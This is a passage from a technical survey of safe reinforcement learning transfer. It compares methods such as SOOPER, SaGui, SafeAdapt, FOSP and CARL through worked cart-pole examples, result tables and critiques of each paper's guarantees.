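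SOOPER trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second, and delays in its controls and position measurements made it harder to drive. With a prior from a simulator, the car earned about twice as much reward by the end of training as with the prior alone. Average cost stayed within budget throughout training, over five seeds. The experiment also worked with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

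The car could hit some tyres and still stay within budget. The cost of a collision depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds little to the total and a fast crash adds a lot. This way of measuring cost is sensible for a small car among tyres. A machine that must never touch a person would need a different cost, and even then a guarantee about expected cost would not be enough.

### What each method needs and where it stops exploration

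| | Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | Wendl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A simulator that can start in any state, a continuous margin and a set of safe states | A prior policy that meets the budget under all dynamics considered possible, and an initial model or data |
| Reason for a switch | The slowest tenth of recoveries takes too long, or the predicted path comes too close to failure | Cost so far plus pessimistic predicted cost reaches the budget |
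| When the new policy regains control | When the risk of its action falls to the lower threshold | At the start of the next episode |
| Promise | None, but few mistakes in tests | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability, if the assumptions hold |
| Changes tested | Goals and starting states | Dynamics, size of the goal, and a move from simulator to hardware |
| What learns in the new task | The new policy only | The new policy, the dynamics model and the cost estimates |

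The rule with the flag requires less mathematics from the designer than SOOPER does, because it needs no model of the dynamics during new learning and no bound on how far they differ from the simulator's. But it relies more on the simulator, because its critics remain frozen. If the pole were heavier than in the simulator, their estimates would be wrong and nothing in the method would correct them. SOOPER can correct its estimates as data arrive, provided that the initial prior and error range were cautious enough to keep the agent safe in the meantime.

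The two methods also restrict exploration differently over time. With frozen critics and fixed thresholds, a goal 2.1 units from the centre is as hard to reach after 500,000 steps as at the start, except that the new policy may learn to approach it more smoothly. SOOPER's restrictions loosen as its model's uncertainty decreases, but they may be more disruptive early on because a single switch disables the new policy for the rest of the episode.

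Better data can't remove every restriction in SOOPER. Even with a perfect model, its rule adds up the cost of following the prior policy after each action. If the prior cannot bring the cart back from a position near the end of the track within the remaining budget, the rule keeps the new policy away, even though the new policy might have learned to handle that position. The rule with the flag has the same limitation, because it measures how quickly the safety policy could recover. The new policy can enter such positions only if the safety policy improves, through longer pretraining or further training in the new task.

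## Teaching and fine-tuning from a safe policy

Methods that use switching rules leave the safety policy unchanged and train a second policy alongside it. *Fine-tuning*, which keeps a single policy and continues training it on the new reward, seems simpler. The agent starts out safe, and the cost constraint from pretraining can still apply.

### Continuing to train the safe policy

Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a baseline in three Safety Gym tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without touching hazards. The static task has one hazard, and nothing moves between episodes. The semi-dynamic task has four hazards and four vases in fixed places, but the goal moves. In the dynamic task, eight hazards, a vase and the goal all move. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step counts as 1 towards the safety budget, which is 5, 8 and 25 for the three tasks respectively.

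Yang and colleagues pretrained one agent with the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic and another with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps each policy update small to satisfy the constraint. Both agents earned a reward for moving, subject to the cost budget. They could already sense the goal, an advantage the SaGui guide lacked. The researchers then switched to the new task's reward and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

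Pretraining did not make either agent safer. Both broke the constraint during training, as the same algorithms did when trained from scratch, and pretraining sometimes made the final policy worse. The one exception was in the static task, where pretraining greatly improved CPO's final policy.

Further training can also make an agent unsafe in the task where it first learned to be safe. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measured this on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Agents were trained to be safe on one lake, then retrained with PPO on a lake with different holes. Back on the first lake, they still chose a safe action in 88 per cent of the squares next to a hole, but only one agent in ten stayed out of the holes, because a few wrong choices were enough to ruin the whole path. In a second game, where the agent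 collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, retraining also introduced unsafe choices, but none of them were on the paths the agents took.

The change of task seems to matter more than the extra training. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) pretrained SafeDreamer, a safe agent with a learned world model, on recordings from five simulated tasks. When it continued learning in the same tasks with the same rewards, its average cost per episode fell in all five, in one case from 8.6 to 0.3.

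### How a new reward undoes safe behaviour

A Lagrangian agent chooses actions by their estimated return minus $\lambda$ times their estimated cost. Pretraining sets $\lambda$ to suit the old reward. Suppose a hard push on the cart has an estimated return of 10 and a cost of 0.10, while a gentle push has a return of 9 and a cost of 0.02. With $\lambda = 20$, the hard push scores 8 and the gentle one 8.6, so the agent pushes gently. If the new task raises the returns to 40 and 30, the scores become 38 and 29.6, and the agent pushes hard. The gentle push scores higher again only when $\lambda$ exceeds 125, and $\lambda$ rises only while the agent is over its cost budget.

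The old value estimates also hinder adaptation. A critic trained on a reward for moving assigns a higher value to running fast along the track than to stopping at a mark. Until it relearns these values, it trains the policy towards behaviour that the new task doesn't reward. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why the pretrained soft actor-critic adapted badly, though they ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

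The cost critic also goes out of date, because it estimates the risk of continuing with the old policy. If the cart is 1.8 units from the centre and moving right, the old policy would brake, with a risk of 0.01, but the new one would keep going towards a mark at 2.1 units, with a risk of 0.2. The critic cannot learn this higher risk until the new policy has produced some data, including failures.

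Finally, one set of weights controls the policy's actions in every state. An update that improves the action in one state can change it in another, and if the agent never visits the second state during the new task, nothing corrects the error. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. On Frozen Lake it happened even though the agent's input included a label for the current lake, so the network could in principle have kept a separate behaviour for each.

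### A student that imitates its guide

Yang and colleagues therefore start a new policy, the *student*, and leave the guide frozen. The student earns the new task's reward plus a bonus for acting as the guide would:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{guide}}\big(a \mid \Xi(s)\big)$$

The function $\Xi$ converts a state of the new task into one that the guide can take as input. In these tests, it does this by deleting the sensor readings for the goal. The bonus comes from a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student's action probabilities are from the guide's. That penalty also contains the student's log-probability, which is combined with soft actor-critic's usual bonus for randomness.

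The weight $\lambda$ is the same multiplier that enforces the cost constraint, so the pull towards the guide fades without a schedule once the student is safe. For example, suppose the guide chooses a gentle push half the time and a hard push one time in a hundred. The bonus for the hard push is then 7.8 lower than for the gentle one when $\lambda = 2$, but only 0.4 lower when $\lambda = 0.1$. If the hard push adds 3 to the task reward by bringing the cart to its goal sooner, the student will avoid it at first and use it later, once $\lambda$ has fallen.

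Imitation affects what the student learns, but it doesn't stop an untrained student from driving into a hazard. Yang and colleagues address this with a switching rule in which the student starts each episode and the guide takes over for the rest of it after the first step with a cost. Unlike SOOPER's rule, which is triggered by a predicted cost, this one is triggered only after a cost has occurred.

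The rule therefore allows some cost in every episode. This is reasonable for a robot that can roll through a hazard, but the rule would be useless for a cart that incurs a cost only when its pole falls, because the guide would take over after the pole had fallen.

Whether the total stays within budget depends on the guide. If the guide meets the budget $d$ from any state where it takes over, and the first cost comes at step $t$, the expected discounted cost of the episode is at most $\gamma^t(1 + \gamma d)$. With $d = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 5.95 at $t = 0$, slightly over budget, and below 5 for $t \geq 18$. Yang and colleagues train the guide to meet the budget from the states in its replay buffer, but a student may hand over in a state that the guide has never seen.

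The student learns from batches in which three quarters of the transitions are its own and a quarter are the guide's. The guide's actions count for less if the student would rarely choose them. Each action's weight is the student's probability of choosing it divided by the guide's, kept between 0.1 and 2. Without this correction, the critics could diverge when most of the data come from a policy very unlike the student.

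### What kept the student safe

With this switching rule, SaGui stayed within budget throughout training in all three tasks. The only other method to do so was expert guided policy optimization (EGPO), which relies on an expert already trained on the new task. EGPO's learned policy never became safe without the expert, whereas SaGui's student ended up safe and successful on its own. Yang and colleagues report these results as plots without a table, and don't count the interactions used to pretrain the guide.

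They also tried replacing the rule with a schedule that used the guide less often as training went on. This version exceeded the budget in the two harder tasks. A fixed schedule gives the student control whether or not it has become safe, and collects too little of the student's own experience early in training.

The ablations, all in the static task, separate the effects of imitation and switching:

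- When the student collected all the data itself, it still became safe in the end but broke the constraint early on.
- When the guide collected all the data, collection was safe, but the student did not learn a safe policy that solved the task well.
- When the weight on imitation was fixed, or fell at a constant rate, training was just as safe but the student learned more slowly.

So the guide's takeovers protected the agent during training, and the adaptive weight on imitation mainly sped up learning. Removing the switching rule but keeping the imitation bonus would lose the early safety that the guide was meant to provide.

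### When a safe policy stays safe exactly

Yang and colleagues' theorem about safe transfer covers the guide but not the student. Besides the same actions and a budget that is no stricter, it requires $\Xi$ to preserve expected cost, which means that two target states with the same image must be equally dangerous:

$$\Xi(s_1) = \Xi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q_c^{\pi}(s_1,a) = Q_c^{\pi}(s_2,a)$$

The proof imagines an agent that takes $T$ steps in the source task and then continues in the target. Adding one more source step never changes the expected cost, so by induction the guide's cost is the same in both tasks. The result follows in one line:

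$$Q_c^{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_c^{\text{source}}\big(\Xi(s),a\big) \le d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}}$$

As written, the condition on $\Xi$ applies to every policy in the target task, which is too strong even for the cart with a movable goal. A policy that chases the goal is more dangerous when the goal is near the end of the track, so deleting the goal from the state would not preserve the policy's cost. But the proof needs the condition only for policies that ignore the parts of the state that $\Xi$ deletes, including the guide.

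A change of dynamics does break the premise. Suppose the simulator had only a light pole, while the new task uses a light pole in half its episodes and a heavy one in the rest. The mapping keeps the cart's four usual numbers and deletes the pole's mass. The guide then receives the same state for both poles, although it fails 1 per cent of the time with the light one and 15 per cent with the heavy one. It easily met a 5 per cent failure budget in the simulator, but it fails 8 per cent of the time in the new task. Adding the mass to the guide's state and pretraining with both poles would restore the premise, though the designer would have to know beforehand that the mass could vary.

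The last line of the proof also holds only if the guide meets its budget from every state, whereas a CMDP normally constrains only the average over the starting states. A guide that is safe only on that average may exceed its budget when the starting states change.

The two tasks in SaGui's experiments differed only in the goal and its reward, so the premise held by design. The experiments are good evidence that a student can learn safely under the theorem's conditions, but they don't test what happens when the physics changes.

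### A teacher for changing lanes

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, which shares an author with SaGui, applies much the same design to a simulated car on a motorway. Its method, SRATRL, pretrains a teacher in simpler traffic, rewarding it for moving. The student must then reach the rightmost lane quickly without a collision. The student gets a similar bonus for imitating the teacher, and SRATRL again gives less weight to teacher actions that the student would rarely take.

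The cost here measures how closely the car follows or precedes another. It is zero if the gap is at least 1.2 seconds of travel and rises to 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, the cost is zero for a gap of 24 metres and 0.5 for a gap of 12 metres. The teacher takes over for the rest of the episode once the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so it can act before a crash.

SRATRL's main change is to adjust this threshold after each epoch of training:

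$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat{r})$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the share of recent steps that the teacher controlled, and $r^*$ is a reference share, which gave the best results at 5 per cent. With that setting, if the teacher has controlled 15 per cent of recent steps, the threshold drops by 0.05 and the teacher takes over sooner. If it has controlled 1 per cent, the threshold rises by 0.02, so a student that seldom needs help can get closer to other cars before the teacher intervenes.

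The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in a crash. In the last column, the surrounding cars repeat movements recorded on a US motorway.

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| EGPO | 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian from scratch | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% |
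| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian, from scratch | 6% | 8% | 9% | 39% |

In simulated traffic, SRATRL had 75 per cent fewer crashes on average than PPO-Lagrangian, the main baseline, and drove 6.9 per cent faster. Fine-tuning worked better here than in Safety Gym. The fine-tuned teacher crashed less often than either agent that learned from scratch, although it drove closer to other cars than PPO-Lagrangian did, with an average cost of 0.84 against 0.68 in medium traffic. These results were measured after training, so they give little indication of how many crashes each method had while learning.

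The small differences in the table call for caution. Each seed had 100 test episodes, so crash rates of 1 and 3 per cent mean one and three crashes per seed, and the paper gives the number of seeds only as "multiple". In recorded traffic, SRATRL's lead over the fine-tuned teacher falls to one percentage point. All the methods crashed more often there, perhaps partly because replayed cars can't brake or swerve to avoid the agent.

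The ablations show that takeovers alone can produce an unsafe student. With a fixed threshold and neither the imitation bonus nor the weighting of teacher data, the student crashed in 34 to 39 per cent of test episodes, far more often than agents that had no teacher. If the teacher finishes every episode that turns dangerous, the student gets little practice at getting out of danger. Restoring the bonus and the weighting cut the crash rate to between 6 and 9 per cent, but only the adjustable threshold brought it below PPO-Lagrangian's.

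The teacher was useful even though it drove badly on the new task. On its own in medium traffic, it crashed in 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained student, but it earned a reward of only 30, while the final student earned 47. The paper also proves a bound on how far the return of the mixed behaviour can be from the teacher's. The bound concerns reward, and the paper does not claim to guarantee that the car meets its safety constraint.

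### Confining the weights to a certified region

Anisimov and colleagues fine-tune the original policy but limit how far its weights can move. Their method, SafeAdapt, first calculates a range for each weight such that any combination of weights within those ranges gives a policy that is safe in the old task. PPO then trains the policy on the new task as usual. After each update, SafeAdapt moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end of that range.

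The calculation begins with a list of dangerous states, where at least one action could lead to failure on the next step. In each of these states, the policy's most probable action must be safe. Training can't adjust the ranges directly to meet this requirement, because the most probable action changes in jumps. Anisimov and colleagues instead use a smoother condition that implies the requirement is met. If $M$ actions are safe, their total probability must exceed $M/(1+M)$. With three safe actions and one unsafe action, the total must be above 75 per cent. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25 per cent and the unsafe action has a probability below it, so the most probable action is safe.

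The method checks all the weights in a region at once using *interval bound propagation*, which carries ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Suppose the input is 3, and the scores of a safe and an unsafe action are this input times weights of 2 and 1.5. If each weight can move by 0.2, the safe score lies between 5.4 and 6.6 and the unsafe one between 3.9 and 5.1, so the safe action scores higher everywhere in the region. If a PPO update would lower the first weight to 1.6, the method sets it to 1.8 instead. Each weight could move by almost 0.25 before the two score ranges met, and the method searches for the largest region that passes its test.

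The table compares SafeAdapt with plain PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method for reducing forgetting. EWC penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them.

| Lake and measure | Plain PPO | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4: dangerous states with a safe choice, old lake | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 × 4: safe paths, old lake | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4: success, new lake | 100% | 100% | 100% |
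| 8 × 8: dangerous states with a safe choice, old lake | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| 8 × 8: safe paths, old lake | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8: success, new lake | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Anisimov and colleagues prove the safety result, so the three 100 per cent figures for the old lake were certain in advance. It was uncertain whether the certified region would contain a policy good enough for the new task. On the small lake it did, and on the larger one success dropped to 88 per cent. Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so the region may leave less room for learning in a bigger problem.

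The guarantee covers only the old task, which is narrower than the phrase "provably safe policy updates" in the paper's title suggests. The agent can fall into the new lake's holes any number of times while it learns where they are. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas PPO explores by sampling actions according to their probabilities. SafeAdapt is therefore a way to preserve a machine's safety on an old task it will return to, but something else has to protect the machine in the new one.

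The cart-and-pole task violates two further assumptions. The designer must be able to list every dangerous state, which is possible on a grid but not when positions and angles vary continuously. Each of those states must also have at least one safe action, as in SQRL's theorem, which is false for the cart.

### From recordings to a real robot arm

Cao and colleagues study a policy that is pretrained on recordings and then encounters situations the recordings lack. They argue that direct fine-tuning goes wrong because the policy faces too many demands at once: it must avoid safety violations, earn reward and stay close to the recorded behaviour, while its world model makes more errors in unfamiliar scenes. Their method, FOSP, separates these demands by state and then by policy.

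During pretraining, the policy learns to imitate recorded actions, some more strongly than others. The weight of an action is

$$w(s,a) = \big(1-u(s)\big)\,e^{\beta_1 A_r(s,a)} + u(s)\,e^{-\beta_2 A_c(s,a)}$$

Here $u(s)$ is the estimated probability that the policy will ever violate the constraint from state $s$. $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average action would. Suppose both are 0.1 for some action, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 10, as in the experiments. The action's weight is then 2.5 where $u(s)$ is 0.1 and 0.6 where $u(s)$ is 0.9. The policy therefore gives more priority to avoiding cost, and less to gaining reward, as a violation becomes more likely.

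In the new task, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a second one alongside it. At every step, both policies propose an action, and the agent picks one at random, with the higher-scoring action more likely to be chosen. The score is the action's estimated return minus its estimated cost, each divided by its largest possible value. The old policy can therefore keep acting where the new one still scores lower, and the new policy gradually takes over as its scores improve.

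The strength of the preference depends on a temperature setting, which divides the scores. If the old policy's action scores 0.3 and the new one's 0.1, a temperature of 0.1 gives the old action an 88 per cent chance. Cao and colleagues list a temperature of 10, which by their formula would give it 50.5 per cent. Either their code uses the number differently or the selection rule contributed little to safety. Even with a strong preference, the rule has no limit above which it rejects an action, so it depends entirely on the accuracy of the learned scores.

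In simulation, Cao and colleagues used the same five camera-based tasks for recordings and further training, with five seeds. By the end, FOSP averaged a safety cost of 0.54 per episode, compared with 1.01 for the fine-tuned SafeDreamer, and earned more reward in every task. Most of the difference came from one button-pressing task, where FOSP's cost was 2.1 and SafeDreamer's was 4.5. In a separate test, they pretrained on one navigation task and continued training on another with more hazards and more types of hazard, and FOSP again learned more safely than SafeDreamer.

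The final policy was aggressive and often violated the constraint when most of the recordings were safe, and it was too cautious to explore when most were unsafe. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to the world model, which predicts costs badly if it has seen too few safe or unsafe examples. Their finding supports the earlier argument that a critic learns little about danger from recordings without failures.

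The hardest tests in this group used a real robot arm, which had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. Cao and colleagues recorded 200 attempts by a human operator, 50 of which included a collision, and pretrained the policy on them. They then changed the task by giving the obstacles or the target a new shape, or by adding obstacles, and fine-tuned the policy for 40 update steps. Each figure in the table comes from 20 tests.

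| Changed task | Success before, during and after fine-tuning | Collisions before, during and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 45%, 65% | 50%, 40%, 20% |
| 2 | 30%, 35%, 60% | 50%, 45%, 30% |
| 3 | 20%, 40%, 50% | 60%, 40%, 20% |

A small amount of practice improved both success and safety in all three tasks. But the pretrained policy was far from safe when first tested with the new obstacles, and the arm still hit something in at least 40 per cent of tests during learning. An appendix to the paper states that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero violations, which conflicts with the paper's own counts. Collisions with small blocks on a table do little enough harm to be acceptable during learning, but a designer who cannot tolerate collisions would need to add a filter or a switching rule with an explicit limit on risk.

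## Learning safety across many tasks

Pretraining on several tasks can help an agent distinguish what is dangerous in every task from what is only unhelpful in one. Data from a single task does not separate the two. For example, if the cart practises only balancing at the centre of its track, drifting right and running off the end both lower its return. If it also practises travelling to marks on both sides, drifting right is sometimes useful, while running off the end is bad in every task.

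Methods differ in how much of that knowledge they carry over. Some reuse only a description of how close each state is to danger, and others reuse a bias against certain actions. The methods that carry over the most reuse a whole policy, which adapts to the new task as it gathers experience.

### A forecast of the steps until danger

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) proposes SRPL, a method that shares a description of danger across tasks. SRPL trains a "steps-to-cost" network to estimate how many actions the agent will take before it enters an unsafe state. The policy receives this estimate along with the ordinary state.

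After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of actions that followed before an unsafe one. If the cart fell at step 60, the state at step 50 gets the label 10. If the episode had no unsafe state, all its states get the longest label, which equals a fixed safety horizon. The network outputs a probability $p_t(s)$ for each number of steps $t$, and training minimises

$$L(s) = -\log p_{\delta}(s)$$

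where $\delta$ is the state's label. Like a distributional critic, the network predicts a whole distribution, but it learns from observed outcomes instead of its own estimates for the next state.

The distribution contains information that a single risk score lacks. Suppose the horizon is 40 steps and the network groups the steps into tens. In one state, it predicts a 30 per cent chance of a fall in steps 1 to 10 and no chance of one in steps 11 to 40. In another, it predicts the same 30 per cent chance, but in steps 21 to 30. An undiscounted risk score would be 0.3 for both states, although the policy has much more time to act in the second.

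Mani and colleagues first tested the idea on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into water. After early penalties, an ordinary agent learned low values for every square and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When its input also included the exact distance to the nearest water, the agent explored more of the grid and learned to reach the goal.

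With a learned network, the gains were smaller but consistent. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, the constrained algorithm CPO dropped the pen 6,667 times during training, compared with 4,797 times for the version with SRPL. In Safety Gym's goal task, SRPL nearly doubled CPO's return, from 6.25 to 11.63. The average cost during training fell by about 7 per cent, from about 16 to 15 per 1,000 steps, which is still above the budget of 10. The paper reports a reduction of 19.7 per cent, which matches the fall in the part of the cost that exceeds the budget.

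To test transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the steps-to-cost network on a Safety Gym task in which a robot presses buttons in the right order, then used it in the goal task. Wrong buttons, fixed hazards and moving objects are dangers in the button task, so the two tasks differ in both their goals and where costs arise.

In one set of runs, a policy that started from scratch in the new task with the frozen network learned faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner. But its final performance was worse than that of a policy whose steps-to-cost network had been trained in the goal task from the beginning. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the different distribution of costly states. Fine-tuning the transferred network removed this difference, and the agent still met the limit sooner than one that learned the network from scratch.

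In the other runs, the policy was transferred too. Plain CPO then learned faster than it had from scratch. Adding the frozen network sped up learning further, and fine-tuning the network gave the fastest learning and the best compliance with the cost limit. So the network contained useful knowledge beyond what was in the old policy, though the evidence comes from a single pair of tasks.

SRPL has no rule for rejecting an action, so an untrained policy can take an unsafe action even when the forecast is correct. The method speeds up learning about danger but does not make the first episodes safe.

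The labels also depend on what earlier policies did, so the network may predict a fall from states where the new policy could recover. Mani and colleagues still recommend data from many policies, because it covers more states. In their ablation, a network trained on such data did better than one trained only on the current policy's runs, and a single failure estimate for the current policy didn't help. They also acknowledge that the start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state counts as safe, because the danger lies beyond the horizon.

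### Earlier modules that carry over actions

Six years earlier, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for actions that are bad in every known task. Their method uses critics the agent has already learned for several tasks with the same dynamics. For each task, it calculates how far an action's estimated return falls below the best available return, as a fraction of that best return. If the best return in a state is 10 and a push towards the wall has returns of 4, 5 and 6 in three tasks, the shortfalls are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The method would usually treat a push as safe if it were ideal in two tasks and had a shortfall of 0.6 in the third.

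The method trains a separate critic, called a *prior*, on the consistently bad actions. While the agent explores a new task, the method replaces most proposed actions that the prior rates as worse than average. The designer doesn't have to write a cost function, but the rewards in the old tasks must already have penalized the danger, for example with −1 for hitting an obstacle. In a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards, the prior reduced collisions, though a Lagrangian agent with direct access to the cost was much safer. Each method had only three runs.

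The prior depended on the map on which the agent learned it. In a grid world where the agent observed only its own coordinates, Karimpanal and colleagues added and removed obstacles, and the old prior was still a useful starting point for learning a new one. When they moved most obstacles two squares up and to the right, the old prior didn't help and slightly increased the initial error. These tests measured prediction error, not collisions.

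A module that senses hazards directly should depend less on the map. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, trained one for a Safety Gym robot that detects hazards by lidar. Their "instinct" network receives the sensor readings and the action that the policy proposes. It outputs an action of its own and a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and the robot performs

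$$a = m\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{instinct}}$$

The policy has control when $m$ is near 1, and the instinct replaces it as $m$ approaches 0. Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals in a room without hazards. They then froze the policy, added 24 hazards and trained the instinct to avoid them. The instinct's reward shrinks as $m$ falls, which discourages needless intervention. The published formula multiplies progress towards the goal by −99 in a collision, so colliding while moving away from the goal would earn a positive reward. This may have caused no obvious problems because the frozen policy was good at approaching goals.

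With the instinct in place, a new policy with random weights learned to press buttons among hazards in new positions. Over ten training runs, each of about 64,500 episodes, the median number of collisions was 608, or about one in 106 episodes. Policies without the instinct collided far more often, whether they started from scratch or had been pretrained among hazards. Results were similar when the robot had to push a box. Both tests assumed that the same kind of hazard stayed dangerous and looked the same to the sensors.

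*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recombines whole policies. The method requires that all tasks have the same dynamics and that their rewards and costs are weighted sums of shared features, such as time spent at a particular mark. For each known policy, the agent learns how much of each feature will follow an action. These amounts are the policy's *successor features*. Multiplying them by a new task's weights gives the old policy's return and cost in that task without running it there.

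Suppose the cart must now spend its time at the right-hand mark, and the cost is the time it spends near the ends of the track. The table shows two known policies, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost.

| | Time at the right-hand mark | Time near the ends | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Policy B | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest score under any known policy. It also uses the known policies to estimate $\lambda$, raising $\lambda$ as long as the best-scoring policy exceeds the budget. With a budget of 1, $\lambda$ settles at 0.8, where A and B both score 7.6. The agent can therefore choose a sensible $\lambda$ before it has incurred any costs in the new task, which the ordinary Lagrangian method can't do.

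In three simulated environments, this method generally had the fewest failures of the five that Feng and colleagues compared, but exploration still caused some. Estimating $\lambda$ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The tasks had different goals and rewards. In principle, the mathematics also allows the cost, and therefore the definition of failure, to differ between tasks, provided that the known features can express that cost.

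### Caution when the physics is unknown

These action modules all assume fixed dynamics, so a heavier or longer pole would make them unreliable. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) designed CARL (cautious adaptation in RL) for such changes. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, they compare the agent to an experienced driver who drives a rental car slowly until she knows how it brakes and steers.

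CARL trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state in many simulated environments with different physics. The networks never receive a label for the current environment. For example, if the same push has different results with short and long poles, the networks' predictions spread over both results. This training turns part of the agent's uncertainty about the physics into variation in the data, which the networks can learn.

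The agent plans by simulating many sequences of actions and predicting a range of outcomes for each, then carries out the first action of the best sequence. In pretraining, the best sequence is the one with the highest average return. In the new environment, CARL averages only the worst half of each sequence's predicted returns, which is the tail mean with $\alpha = 0.5$.

Suppose half the predicted runs behave as if the pole were short and half as if it were long. Moving quickly to the goal earns 100 with a short pole and 20 with a long one, while moving slowly earns 55 with either. Moving quickly has the higher average, 60, but earns only 20 in the worst half of the runs, so the agent moves slowly. CARL keeps training its model on the new data. If the pole turns out to behave like a short one, the predictions for moving quickly narrow towards 100 and the agent speeds up.

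If a designer can label catastrophic states during pretraining, a second version of the method can be used to predict them directly. It scores each plan by its average return minus a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophe along the way. It can therefore avoid dangers that don't lower the reward, such as cutting a corner over the kerb.

The tests changed the machine more than most transfer experiments do:

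- On cart-pole, the pole's length ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 in pretraining. The new environments had lengths of 0.3, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and one had a familiar length of 0.6.
- A simulated running robot had a different joint disabled from those disabled in pretraining. Touching the floor with its head was a catastrophe.
- A simulated car was wider than before.
- A robotic hand had to manipulate larger balls.

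CARL earned more reward with fewer catastrophes than meta-learning and other methods within a few episodes in each setting. The result with the poles is encouraging because the longest was about three times as long as any in pretraining. But learning caution with poles of up to 0.8 doesn't guarantee caution with one of 2.5, because all the networks in the ensemble may underestimate the risk at that length.

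### Safe meta-learning

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new task from little experience. In a common version, training searches for initial weights that a few updates can adapt to any of the tasks. When adding a safety constraint, designers must decide whether the agent has to be safe in each task or only on average across them.

*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the reward lost and the constraint violations, averaged over tasks. The bounds become tighter as the tasks become more similar. However, a policy can be dangerous in one task even if its average over tasks is safe, just as it can be dangerous in one episode even if its average over episodes is safe. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) aims for a guarantee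 in the test task, and reports higher rewards than earlier constrained and safe meta-learning methods in gridworld navigation.

In 2021, Luo and colleagues applied meta-learning to the safety critic. They trained a critic across several environments, adapted it to a new one with a small set of recordings, and combined it with a recovery policy. This extends the critics described earlier to several source environments, but the method needs those recordings before it can adapt the critic.

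*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) represents the agent's uncertainty about the task as a *belief*, a probability for each possible task, and adds it to the physical state. A critic uses this combined state to estimate the probability that the agent will avoid unsafe regions forever. The agent uses this estimate to filter its actions and to constrain policy updates.

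Suppose that in some state the agent could keep a light pole upright with a probability of 0.99 and a heavy one with a probability of 0.60, using the same actions. If it considers both poles equally likely, its chance of staying safe is about 0.80. If the pole then responds to a gentle push as a light one would, and the agent becomes 90 per cent sure that it is light, the chance rises to about 0.95. If the agent must keep this chance above 0.9, its new belief may allow a manoeuvre that it had to avoid before. Because the critic also accounts for how the agent's beliefs may change later, it can in principle assign a higher value to testing the pole gently before a risky move. Li and colleagues show that the value satisfies a Bellman equation, so the agent can learn it step by step, as with an ordinary critic. They report that experiments on meta-learning benchmarks support the method.

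### Adapting through a growing history

Many meta-learning methods change the policy's weights in the new task, which can cause the forgetting seen in fine-tuning. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed. The policy takes as input the history of its interaction with the new task, including earlier episodes, and its behavior changes as this history grows.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, pretrain such a policy with a method called SCARED. Let $G_k$ and $C_k$ be the return and cost of the $k$-th episode in a task, and $d$ the budget. The objective is

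$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d \;\text{ for every } k$$

As in SOOPER, the constraint applies to every episode. SCARED gives all the episodes the same multiplier, but penalises only the cost above the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} G_k\right] - \lambda \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k] - d\big)$$

Suppose the expected costs of three episodes are 9, 4 and 2, and the budget is 5. The average cost is 5, so these episodes would satisfy a constraint on the average. SCARED, however, penalises the excess of 4 in the first episode and raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the worst excess. Moeini and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for each episode, but found training less stable.

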